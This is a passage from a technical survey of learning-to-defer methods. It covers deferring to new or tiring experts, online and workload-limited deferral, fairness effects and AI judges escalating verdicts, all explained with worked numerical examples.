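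The image tests used CIFAR-10, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each simulated expert always identified one class correctly, or five of the 43 classes for traffic signs. On the other classes, it was right with probability p and otherwise guessed. Training used ten experts, and testing used five of those and five new ones. The context sets had 50 images, or 140 for skin lesions. At p = 0.1, when the experts differed most, the adaptive system was clearly more accurate than one trained for the average expert. This advantage shrank as p approached 0.95 and the experts became nearly identical.

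Attention helped most when the labels didn't show which classes an expert knew. Tailor and colleagues grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories and created experts who knew only three of the five original classes in each of four categories. The context set recorded only the broad category, so the system had to compare images to find the expert's strengths.

Adapting adds little time. The version with attention took 15 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with 10 seconds for the system that does not adapt. Tailor and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the average-expert system on each context set, which took 248 seconds and gave less accurate deferrals.

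However, these experts are unusually easy to tell apart. Fifty CIFAR-10 images contain about five from each class. At p = 0.1, an expert who doesn't know a class is right 19% of the time, counting lucky guesses, and would get all five right about once in 4,000 tries. So five images are enough to recognise a specialist. It takes far more images to distinguish a radiologist who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. Even with 100 readings of similar X-rays, the estimate of a radiologist's accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points.

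If a new expert has not labelled any cases, the system keeps nearly 99% of cases for the classifier. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, but it is safe only if the classifier is good enough to work alone, and training does not guarantee that the system will behave this way. As a fallback, they suggest a second system trained for the average expert, which seems the better choice when most experts outperform the classifier on hard cases.

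*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian model of expert behaviour, which helps when an expert has given few answers. As a simple example, suppose radiologists are typically right on 60% of X-rays like this one, and the system gives that prior the weight of ten readings. A newcomer who gets four out of five right then has an estimated accuracy of (6 + 4)/(10 + 5), or 67%, instead of 80%. As readings accumulate, the newcomer's own record outweighs the prior.

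All such methods rely on the newcomer resembling the people in the training data. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* attributes failures on unusual newcomers to the use of networks that process each class in its own fixed position. Such a network, trained on specialists in pus and in blood, can learn to recognise those two types of person but may fail to make use of the first specialist in fluid. The proposed network treats the classes symmetrically, so renumbering them cannot change a decision. It can therefore apply what it learned from the pus specialists to specialists in other classes.

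### Experts who tire or improve

The same person's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues found nine CIFAR-10H annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

Their deferral system uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary z_t of the session and updates it with every case:

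z_t = ψ(z_{t−1}, f_t, m̂_{t−1}).

Here f_t stands for the features of the current image, and m̂_{t−1} is 1 if the expert's last checked answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The network computes both the class scores and the deferral score from z_t. During training, it receives the expert's result, right or wrong, at every step. In use, it keeps the last known result until the next deferral.

A simpler design has one deferral output for each of the 50 positions in a session and ignores feedback. When the three simulated annotators followed their usual patterns, its accuracy was within 0.14 points of the recurrent network's for each of them. But it has no output for images after the 50th, and it cannot adjust when an annotator does unusually well or badly that day. When Mou and colleagues temporarily lowered one annotator's accuracy by a further 15 points, feedback raised the recurrent network's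 accuracy by 0.58 points.

The simulated annotators erred at random, but real ones err more on hard images, so Mou and colleagues replayed the three annotators' actual answers in their original order. The recurrent network beat a system that ignored time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to its gains in the simulation. With only 200 answers per person, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the shape of the expert's decline from a study of radiology residents, who got worse over each working day and partly recovered after a midday break. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over 14 findings, rose from 0.792 to 0.836 when the decline followed the pattern for general radiology, and from 0.774 to 0.806 when it followed the emergency department's. They had exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should expect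 smaller gains. On hate speech, the gains were 1.35 points for an expert who steadily declined and 0.88 for one who improved with practice.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) ties the expert's accuracy to the number of cases handled so far. It makes two assumptions: fatigue follows a predictable curve, and only the cases that the expert handles are tiring. Accuracy starts at w₀, rises to w_peak as the expert warms up, and then falls towards w_base. Mou and colleagues use a version in which u is the share of the session that has passed:

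w(u) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(u/û)² for u ≤ û,

w(u) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(s(u − ū))) for u > û.

The warm-up ends at û, while ū and s set when the decline happens and how steep it is. With this curve, the recurrent network raised accuracy on hate speech from 91.1% to 92.5%.

If work causes the fatigue, comparing accuracies one case at a time is no longer optimal, because each deferral tires the expert for later cases. Suppose a radiologist is right 90% of the time on the first two cases they read in a shift and 60% of the time after that. The classifier is right 80% of the time on the first two X-rays and 50% on the third. Comparing accuracies case by case sends all three to the radiologist, for an expected 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.4 correct answers. If the classifier keeps the second X-ray, the third is only the radiologist's second case, and the expected total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9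 = 2.6.

Planning ahead for an expert's fatigue is a reinforcement learning problem. Mou and colleagues report that the fatigue-aware method solves it under a limit on how many cases the expert may take. The simulated experts never recover during a session, so the method has not yet been trained to schedule breaks.

### Learning while the experts come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* drops the separate training phase. Cases arrive one at a time, each with a list of available experts. The system answers with a class or picks an expert, and the only feedback is whether that choice was right. If it wrongly answers "pus", the feedback doesn't show whether the patch was blood or fluid, and if it defers, the feedback doesn't show whether its own answer would have been correct.

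At step t, the algorithm chooses at random among all available actions with probability γ_t = min(1/2, t^(−1/3)), to check on experts it has stopped asking. It then weights each result by the inverse of the probability of choosing that action, so a result from an action it had a 2% chance of choosing counts fifty times. This weighting makes the estimates right on average but noisy.

The paper measures success by regret, the total loss over T cases minus the total loss of the best fixed linear rule in hindsight. The expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) if the surrogate loss meets certain conditions, including a minimizability gap of zero. The bound on the average extra loss per case shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

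A second theorem improves the rate to √T, but only for streams in which deferring is pointless. Each class has a weight equal to its probability, each expert has a weight of 1 minus the expected cost, and the theorem requires one action to hold nearly all of the total weight on every case. The class weights add up to 1 and an expert's weight is at most 1, so no expert can hold more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only if one class is almost certain and every available expert has an expected cost near 1.

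A method with low regret can also perform badly if the best fixed rule is bad. The theory allows experts' accuracy to drift, but the fixed rule can adjust for the drift only through its inputs, such as the time.

The main experiment used 100,000 Reuters news articles in four categories. Each of three simulated experts knew two categories and guessed on the others, and the categories they knew changed during the experiment. The first expert, for example, moved from categories 1 and 2 to 3 and 4. Experts also joined and left. The system kept choosing experts who were accurate on the articles it sent them, and its overall accuracy rose while the experts were changing. This version used a different update rule from the one in the theorems and explored more, choosing at random on about 6% of the articles. A hospital would have to decide whether it could accept random choices for patients. Restricting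 random choices to sending extra cases to a radiologist would be easier to defend than letting the system try a random diagnosis.

### How finely the rule must separate cases

More data and better feedback can improve the estimate of an expert's accuracy, but Nalisnick and colleagues proved a limit on what calibration alone can achieve. A deferral rule in effect sorts cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same estimate. The rule is calibrated for those groups if each estimate equals the expert's average accuracy in that group.

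Suppose a classifier is right on 50% of the X-rays in each half of a set, while a radiologist is right on 90% of the first half and 30% of the second. A rule that treats all the X-rays as one group estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 60%, which is perfectly calibrated. It therefore defers every case, and the system is right 60% of the time. A rule that separates the halves defers only the first, which raises the system's accuracy to 70%. One-vs-all or the asymmetric softmax would not fix this by itself, because 60% is the correct average for the group.

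The theorem applies when the classifier and the expert are fixed and never equally accurate on a case. A calibrated rule then minimises the system loss if and only if no group contains both cases where the expert is more accurate and cases where the classifier is. The theorem also assumes that the rule receives the classifier's output as well as the input. Madras and colleagues designed their system that way, but most later systems estimate the expert's accuracy from the input alone, so they must also infer from it where the classifier is confident.

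The rule only has to predict whether the expert or the classifier is more likely to be right. It can learn that a dermatologist diagnoses lesions without pigment more accurately than the classifier does, even if it can't diagnose them itself. Nalisnick and colleagues warn that the more specialised the expert's knowledge is, the more of it the rule has to learn, until the expert may no longer be needed, but this probably overstates the problem.

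The expert's accuracy is harder to estimate when it depends on information the system doesn't have. In the running example, half the patients with a given X-ray image have a cough, and only the radiologist knows which ones. The radiologist is right 70% of the time with a cough and 50% without one. The classifier always answers "pus" for this image, which is right 70% of the time with a cough and 30% without. If each deferral adds 0.1 to the loss, keeping every such X-ray and deferring every one both have an expected loss of 0.5. A rule that took the cough into account would defer only the patients without one, for an expected loss of ½ · 0.3 + ½ · 0.6 = 0.45, which is 0.05 lower.

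The paper's account of this loss wrongly compares the expert's accuracy given the hidden information with the classifier's average accuracy, which is 50% here. The cough also changes how often the classifier is right. If readings are free, a system using that comparison would defer the patients with a cough, on whom the radiologist does no better than the classifier, and keep the others. It would be right half the time, which is worse than deferring everyone. The paper's conclusion that hidden information can make the system perform worse still holds, as does its result about the best rule that uses only the image.

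Recording the cough would remove the obstacle, but it would also make it unnecessary to defer these patients. A classifier given this information would answer "pus" for patients with a cough and "blood" for those without, as the radiologist does. Nalisnick and colleagues find that private information is easier to use when a system combines the expert's answer with its own, though the expert must then read every case.

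### When hidden information shaped the records

Hidden information can also corrupt the training data when a system that recommends treatments learns from past decisions, because the records show only the outcome of the treatment each patient received.

Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate of frail patients from 30% to 40% and that of other patients from 70% to 80%. Doctors can see who is frail, but frailty isn't in the records. They give the drug to 80 of 100 frail patients and to 20 of 100 others. In the records, 48% of treated patients recover, compared with 62% of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful even though it helps both groups. Statisticians call this hidden confounding, and more records of the same kind would not correct it.

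*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) proposes deferring when the data don't show whether a treatment would help or harm the patient. The method assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden factor could have influenced the doctors' choices, then calculates the range of treatment effects consistent with the records. If the range includes zero, the system hands the patient to an expert. *B-Learner* (2023) applies the same rule but calculates the range with a newer method. Both papers tested the rule on data from a study of infant health, with simulated outcomes and one relevant variable hidden from the model. In the 2021 tests, the error rate among the remaining recommendations fell as the system deferred more patients.

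That measure counts only the patients the system kept, so it doesn't show whether the expert would have chosen better. It also matters who sets the assumed limit, because a high limit makes the range nearly always include zero, so the system defers almost everyone, while a low one leads it to recommend treatments based on misleading records.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) presents a method for learning a treatment policy together with a rule for routing cases to several human decision-makers, whose time has a cost. Hidden confounding is a problem in this setting, but it is also a reason to defer, because the doctors who caused it had information that the model lacked.

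### Choosing what the expert gets to see

An expert's accuracy on a case also depends on what information the system sends with it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses both an expert and a source of extra information, such as retrieved documents or a test result. The system has to choose before seeing what the source contains.

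Write a_jk(x) for the accuracy of expert j with source k, c_j for the expert's fee and d_k for the price of the source, where k = 0 means no extra information and costs nothing. The optimal system picks the pair with the largest

a_jk(x) − c_j − d_k.

Advice, such as a test result, can change which expert is the best choice. In the earlier example, the general radiologist had a value of 0.58 after a fee of 0.02, and the chest specialist had a value of 0.55 after a fee of 0.15. Now suppose a laboratory test costs 0.05 and raises the general radiologist's accuracy to 62% and the specialist's to 90%. After subtracting the fees and the cost of the test, the general radiologist's value is 0.55 and the specialist's is 0.70, so the system should order the test and send the case to the specialist.

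Montreuil and colleagues prove that an obvious loss for training such a system, the product of one smooth loss for choosing the expert and another for choosing the source of advice, is inconsistent. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.1 without advice and 0.9 with it, and the second has an expected cost of 0.2 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, however, the product gives an expert a score of 2√(uv), where u and v are the expert's expected costs without and with advice. The system picks the second expert, whose score of 0.4 is lower than the first's 0.6, because the product counts the first expert's high cost with advice even though the best choice uses no advice.

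Treating every pair of expert and source as a separate action gives a consistent loss, but it wastes data when the training records include only some of the sources. To make up for the missing ones, training counts each purchased result more heavily. If ρ is the probability of buying a source, Z is 1 when the expert errs with it and 0 otherwise, and C is a fixed upper limit on the cost, the variance of the estimated cost over n records is

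(1/n) · [ Var(Z)/ρ + (1/ρ − 1) · (C − average cost)² ].

The second term comes entirely from chance in which records include the source. Suppose the expert errs 20% of the time with the source, the fees add 0.1, C is 1.2 and half the records include the source. The two terms are then 0.32 and 0.81, so more than 70% of the variance is unrelated to the expert's mistakes.

Montreuil and colleagues reduce this noise by using one expert without advice as a reference, whose answer is available on every record. The system estimates how often the reference fails, and how often each pair errs when the reference succeeds and when it fails. If the reference fails on 20% of cases, and a pair errs on 10% of the cases where the reference succeeds and 60% of those where it fails, the pair's error rate is 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.2. Records without the paid source still improve the estimate of how often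 the reference fails.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on FEVER, a fact-checking task where the advice is retrieved text, and on a task called Sensitive, where the system can buy sensitive features. When the training records included every source, the method had the lowest average loss at every price of advice. When the records included only some of the sources, it did better than training on full records at most of the budgets they compared, because the same money covered more records. These losses come from development data that they also used to choose the reference expert, so results on new cases may be somewhat worse.

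## Limited expert time and unequal errors across groups

The optimal rule decides each case without considering how many others are waiting. Suppose that, for every kind of X-ray, a chest specialist's advantage over the classifier and all the other radiologists is greater than the fee. The rule then sends every X-ray to that specialist, however many arrive that day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* points out that no real team could work this way. A higher fee would reduce the specialist's workload, but someone has to work out how high to set it.

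### A cap on deferrals

Suppose experts can take at most a share b of all cases. If the system keeps every case, its expected number of correct answers is the sum of the top class probabilities. Deferring case x changes that number by

d(x) = a(x) − max_k η_k(x).

The sum doesn't depend on which cases the system defers, so only the gains d(x) matter. The best policy ranks the cases by d(x) and defers from the top until it reaches the cap or the gains fall to zero. Okati and colleagues proved a more general version for any fixed classifier and any loss, in which the system defers when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold t.

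Here are five invented X-rays and a radiologist who has time for two:

| X-ray | Top class probability | Expert accuracy | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Without a fee or a cap, the system would defer all five X-rays. With a cap of two, it defers X-rays 2 and 5, and the expected number of correct answers is 3.60, compared with 3.05 if it defers none. Deferring the two X-rays on which the classifier is least sure (1 and 4) would give 3.20, and deferring the two that the radiologist reads best (3 and 5) would give 3.37.

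Any fee between 0.10 and 0.25 would have picked the same two X-rays. A cap therefore works like a fee whose size depends on how scarce the expert's time is compared with the number of cases that need it. When many X-rays look alike and have exactly the threshold gain, the system should defer just enough of them to fill the cap. The theorem's formula would defer none and leave some of the radiologist's time unused.

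A hospital would choose t from past cases. The cap then holds on average, but a day with many difficult X-rays can still overload the radiologist.

### Assigning a batch to a team

DeCCaF, the method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, handles limited expert time by assigning a whole batch of cases at once, such as one day's work. One model estimates the class probabilities. Another estimates the chance that a given expert is right, using the case and the expert's identity as inputs. A solver then chooses the assignment with the highest total probability of being correct, giving each case to exactly one decision-maker and each expert no more cases than they have time for. The workload limits are used only in this last step, so the models don't need retraining when an expert takes a day off.

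Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct answers than assigning them one at a time, because the best expert for one case may be more useful on another. Suppose two experts can each take one case. The first is right with probability 0.95 on case A and 0.90 on case B, and the second with probability 0.90 on A and 0.50 on B. A system that gives each case in turn to the best available expert assigns A to the first and B to the second, for an expected 1.45 correct answers. Swapping the assignments raises this to 1.80.

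DeCCaF also allows different errors to have different costs. Its test task is to spot fraudulent bank account applications, and in the main setting, rejecting an honest applicant costs 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudulent one. If an application has a 10% chance of fraud, the expected cost is 0.1 for accepting it and 0.9 · 0.057, or about 0.051, for rejecting it. An analyst who misses 20% of frauds and rejects 30% of honest applicants has an expected cost of about 0.035, so the system should defer. A rule based on accuracy would instead accept the application, because accepting all such applications would be right 90% of the time, while the analyst is right only 71% of the time.

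To include these costs, DeCCaF weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. This gives the right decision for a single case but not always for a batch, because the solver adds up the weighted estimates as if every application had the same amount at stake. With the costs above, an application with a 50% chance of fraud has about 3.5 times as much at stake as one with a 10% chance. Multiplying each estimate by the case's expected cost would correct this.

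The tests used synthetic applications based on real ones. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts. With the main cost ratio and the lower of two alert rates, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.4 for DeCCaF, and 3.63 for a one-vs-all system that passed cases to the next-best analyst when the best one had no capacity left. Across six combinations of cost ratio and alert rate, DeCCaF lowered the cost by an average of 8.4%, and it was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of them. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment.

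The paper attributes the improvement to modelling the analysts together. But the one-vs-all system also assigned cases one at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the shared model and how much from the solver. To check how well the systems distributed work among the analysts, the tests gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts, a limit that a bank would have no reason to impose.

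Assigning cases by skill can make good analysts look bad, because the best analyst may get the hardest cases and so have lower measured accuracy. Employers routinely evaluate analysts on such figures. The paper suggests occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh training data.

### When deferring now delays later cases

Batches suit work that can wait until the end of the day, but a harmful post does damage while it waits for a moderator. Every post sent for review also makes later ones wait longer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

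Platforms typically send a post to a reviewer when its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This rule has two weaknesses. First, it can skip a type of post that is harmless on average but occasionally very harmful, even though reviewing that type may prevent more damage than reviewing a borderline type whose posts are all about equally harmful. Second, fixed thresholds ignore how many posts are waiting for review, so they overload reviewers at busy times and leave them underused at quiet ones.

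Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, compares the loss that a review would prevent with the delay it would cause. Suppose 30% of posts of some type are harmful and do 4 units of damage an hour, while the rest bring 1 unit of benefit an hour. The expected loss is 1.2 units an hour from keeping such a post and 0.7 from removing it, so without a review the platform should remove it. If people would see the post for ten hours, a review that shows whether it is harmful prevents an expected loss of 7 units. BACID multiplies this by a constant and admits the post for review if the result exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a constant of 1, it admits the post only if fewer than seven are waiting.

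The reviewers' answers are also the only labels the system can learn from. Lykouris and Weng show that it isn't enough to use optimistic estimates of how much a review would help, a common approach in online learning for getting a system to try out types it knows little about. These estimates count only the benefit for the current post, not the value of its label for later ones. Their learning version therefore also sends in posts whose labels would be especially informative, but allows only one such post in the queue at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' time.

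In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model whose uncertain answers go to a queue for human experts. They prove that the system should defer when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the expert's fee plus the expected cost of the extra congestion. The optimal rule for a single expert still applies, except that the cost of deferral rises as the queue grows.

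The experiments assigned a penalty of 1 to each error, 0.25 to each review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting query. The expert finished a review with probability 0.35 per round. In the last round, when no more queries will arrive, deferring a query adds an expected penalty of about 0.31 if the queue is empty and 0.65 if four queries are waiting. Accepting an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.4, so the system should defer it if the queue is empty and accept it if four queries are waiting.

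The system must also learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it gets a label only when it defers. If the model happens to be right unusually often early on, the system may overestimate its accuracy, stop deferring, and never get the labels that would correct the estimate. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues avoids this by using a statistical lower bound on the model's accuracy. With few labels the bound is low, so the system defers more and collects the labels it needs. Compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies, the extra loss over T queries grows roughly as √T at worst, and only as log T if the accuracies aren't too close to the thresholds for deferring.

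They tested it on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using two small Qwen models. They measured confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On the medical questions, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On those questions, a system that treated agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best learning version, though it was competitive on the mathematics problems. The experts in these simulations never made mistakes, an assumption Lykouris and Weng also make. If the experts could make mistakes, the system would also have to estimate their accuracy, and their answers would no longer be reliable labels.

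### A fair expert can make the system less fair

A system that makes fewer errors overall can still make more of them for some groups of people. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often. They added a penalty to their training loss for differences between two groups in the false-positive and false-negative rates of the whole system's final decisions. In simulations with biased or inconsistent decision-makers, systems that learned to defer were more accurate, fairer or both.

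The penalty has to cover the whole system because fair parts can combine into an unfair system. In their hate-speech task, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as hateful or offensive than other harmless tweets. This gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When they trained the classifier and the deferral rule separately, the combined system had a gap of 0.449, about twice the classifier's.

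One way this can happen is that deferral corrects the classifier's mistakes for one group but not for the other. Suppose each group has 100 harmless tweets and the system defers 20 from each. The expert wrongly flags 5% of harmless tweets in both groups:

| Wrongly flagged, out of 100 | African-American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30 | 10 |
| Expert alone | 5 | 5 |
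| Combined system | 31 | 1 |

Among the other tweets, the classifier has low confidence in its predictions for the ten it would wrongly flag, so they are among the 20 it defers from that group. The expert wrongly flags only one of those 20. But the classifier has high confidence in its 30 wrong predictions on African-American English tweets, so it keeps them. It instead defers 20 tweets from this group that it would have labelled correctly, and the expert wrongly flags one of them. The total number of wrong flags falls from 40 to 32, but the gap between the two groups' rates of wrong flags grows from 20 to 30 percentage points.

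Combining a classifier with an expert can also narrow the gap between groups. Mozannar and Sontag used an expert who made more errors on tweets that were not in African-American English and whose own gap was 0.084. This expert was less fair than the first one, but the combined system's gap was 0.151, which is smaller than the classifier's. Their joint loss didn't significantly reduce discrimination compared with separate training, which isn't surprising, since the loss counts errors regardless of whom they affect.

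Developers can instead limit the gap directly. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) covers caps on deferrals together with several fairness constraints on the system's final decisions. These include demographic parity, which requires similar shares of positive decisions in each group, and equalized odds, which requires similar false-positive and false-negative rates. The mixed-integer program for linear models also accepts such constraints.

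Limiting the gap in wrong flags between groups in effect makes the penalty for an error depend on the group. Suppose harmless tweets in African-American English make up 10% of all tweets and other harmless tweets make up 40%. Adding 0.02 times the gap to the system loss raises the penalty for a wrong flag from 1 to 1.2 in the first group and lowers it to 0.95 in the second. The higher penalty favors deferring tweets in African-American English that the classifier would flag, even when the classifier is fairly confident. But the lower penalty in the second group also lets the system narrow the gap by wrongly flagging more of the other tweets, which helps nobody, so developers should check each group's error rate as well as the difference.

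### When the mix of deferred cases changes the expert

All these rules assume that an expert's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They first showed that deferral systems often send experts a very uneven mix of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three deferral methods handed over about 10% of all test images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. This may be appropriate, because a classifier trained on few examples of a condition may well need help with it.

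They then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images that a deferral system had handed over as smooth or not smooth. Depending on the group, 90%, 50% or 10% of the images were smooth. People correctly identified 62% of the smooth galaxies in the 90% group, 72% in the 50% group and 79% in the 10% group. The pattern was similar for the other galaxies, so people did worse on whichever class was more common. Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones.

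This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. But long runs consist mostly of the common class, so changing to the rare class would often be wrong even without such doubts. The researchers don't consider their explanation settled.

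The participants were recruited through an online platform, got no feedback and didn't know the mix, so trained radiologists may behave differently. If the effect carries over, a deferral rule can make its own estimates of expert accuracy wrong by changing the mix of cases experts see. Suppose a system learns from an even mix that experts identify 72% of smooth galaxies correctly, while its classifier is right on 65% of them. It defers the smooth galaxies, which become most of the experts' cases, and the experts' accuracy on them falls to 62%, so the classifier should have kept them. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling experts that the mix may be uneven, or building its effect on their accuracy into the deferral rule.

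## When an AI judge should pass on a verdict

An AI judge is a model that evaluates the outputs of other models, for example by deciding which of two answers is better or whether a claim is true. Developers use AI judges because there is too much output for people to read. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of comparing a million pairs of answers. Some of these cases may still be better left to a stronger model or a person, and the theory of learning to defer can help identify them.

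### From labels to verdicts

Here the judge is the classifier and its verdict is the label. A stronger model and a person are two experts with different fees. The judge is usually a finished model that nobody will retrain for the task, so the deferral rule should depend on the probability that its actual verdict is right. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that, for two fixed models, the optimal rule is to send the case to the second model if its probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the fee.

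Suppose a judge has compared two answers, and we know how often each possible decision-maker is right on pairs like this one:

| Who decides | Probability of a correct verdict | Fee | Probability minus fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Stronger model | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Person | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The stronger model should decide. The person is the most accurate of the three but ranks last once the fee is counted, and would be the best choice only if the fee were below 0.09.

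A fee of 0.20 means that five reviews cost as much as one wrong verdict. If the verdict determines whether a dangerous answer reaches users, a mistake might cost ten times as much, which would cut both fees to a tenth of their size relative to a mistake. The person is then worth 0.83 and the stronger model 0.778, so the person should decide.

The same choice can come up again after the stronger model has answered. Suppose its answer suggests that it has only a 0.55 chance of being right on this pair, while the person's chance is still 0.85. Asking the person is now worth the 0.20 fee. The 0.02 fee for the stronger model doesn't affect this choice because it has already been spent.

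### How a confidence threshold can pass on the wrong verdicts

Many systems use a simpler rule and hand a case to a human whenever the judge's confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a judge has a 0.60 chance of being right on one case and 0.70 on another, and its stated confidence matches these chances. The first case is a long proof that the human reviewer can't follow well, so the reviewer has a 0.55 chance of being right. The second depends on whether a reply sounds rude, and the reviewer's chance is 0.85. Each review carries a penalty of 0.10.

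The judge should keep the proof and pass on the reply, for a total value of 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35 after the fee. A threshold of 0.65 instead passes on the proof and keeps the reply, for a total of 0.45 + 0.70 = 1.15, which is less than the 1.30 from keeping both. No other threshold would help, because any threshold that passes on the reply also passes on the proof.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that deferring whenever the first model's probability of being right falls below a threshold can match the optimal rule at every rate of deferral, if that probability ranks cases in the same order as the first model's lead in accuracy over the second. This holds if the second model is equally accurate on every case, or if its accuracy falls more slowly than the first model's on harder cases. For example, a threshold could work for a judge with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on three cases and a reviewer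 with accuracies of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80, because the reviewer's advantage grows as the judge's accuracy falls.

Passing on the cases where the first model is least confident can work poorly when the second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small general image classifier with a larger network trained on every dog photograph in the training set but only 2% or 4% of the other photographs. Using a threshold on the small classifier's confidence sent the larger network many photographs without dogs, on which it was often worse than the small classifier. When the larger network was trained on all the photographs, taking its confidence into account helped little.

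Specialists are common among AI judges too. A judge trained to spot unsafe answers may be of little use for comparing summaries. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared a confidence-based cascade with a method that calls specialists only for the types of case where they help. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes deliberately misleading ones, the specialist method had an average squared error of 0.188, against 0.211 for the cascade. It also made 3.5 judge calls per case, against the cascade's 2.5, so some of the improvement may come from the extra calls. On competition mathematics, the cascade was slightly better (0.066 against 0.068).

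Noisy labels can also cause a confidence threshold to defer cases for no benefit. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of some classes, so neither of their two networks could do better than chance on those classes. The first network had low confidence on these images, so the threshold wasted deferrals on them even though the second network did no better.

A judge can be uncertain about a pair of answers because people disagree about which is better, or because it has seen too little similar training data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes. Suppose a judge gives two verdicts, each with a confidence of 0.55. On the first pair, people split 55 to 45, and no other judge can predict an individual's choice more than 55% of the time. The second pair concerns a programming language that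 the judge has rarely seen, and a stronger model might be right 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues' small model therefore also estimates how far a pair is from its training data, and it hands the pair to the stronger model only when that distance is large. This distance helps identify pairs on which the small model could improve, but it doesn't measure whether the stronger model is right about them.

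A threshold can also fail when new cases differ from the training data. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained two networks on data in which some classes had 500 images each and the rest only 50, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. The larger network was more accurate on the rare classes, and a rule that had learned this beat the confidence threshold. An AI judge faces a similar problem when a newly released model's answers look unlike those in the judge's training data.

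All of this assumes that the judge's confidence is at least generally higher for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones. Jung and colleagues found in 2024 that it often was not. They compared randomly chosen correct verdicts with randomly chosen incorrect ones on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers. The correct verdict had the higher confidence 64% of the time for GPT-4-turbo and 46% of the time for Mistral-7B, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

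### What counts as a correct verdict

The numbers in these comparisons mean little until someone decides what makes a verdict correct. Suppose the judge's task is to predict which answer a particular user would prefer, and the system can ask that user. The user's opinion is then correct by definition, so the expert's accuracy is 1 and the optimal rule becomes Chow's confidence threshold, under which the judge keeps its verdict only if its probability of being correct exceeds 1 − c.

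This can change the decision. If the 0.70 and 0.78 in the first table are the chances of matching this user, asking the user is worth 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, more than the stronger model's 0.76. Saketos and colleagues get a threshold rule for the same reason, since their experts never err. The shortcut works only for the person whose opinion defines the truth. A stronger model can be wrong about what the user wants, so the system has to estimate that model's accuracy.

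If the correct verdict is instead the majority view of a large group, a single person can be a weak expert. When 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, a randomly chosen reviewer gives the majority verdict 60% of the time, whereas a judge that has learned what most people like could be right every time. Judges are also often unsure about such disputed pairs, so a confidence threshold sends reviewers many of the cases where one person's opinion is least reliable.

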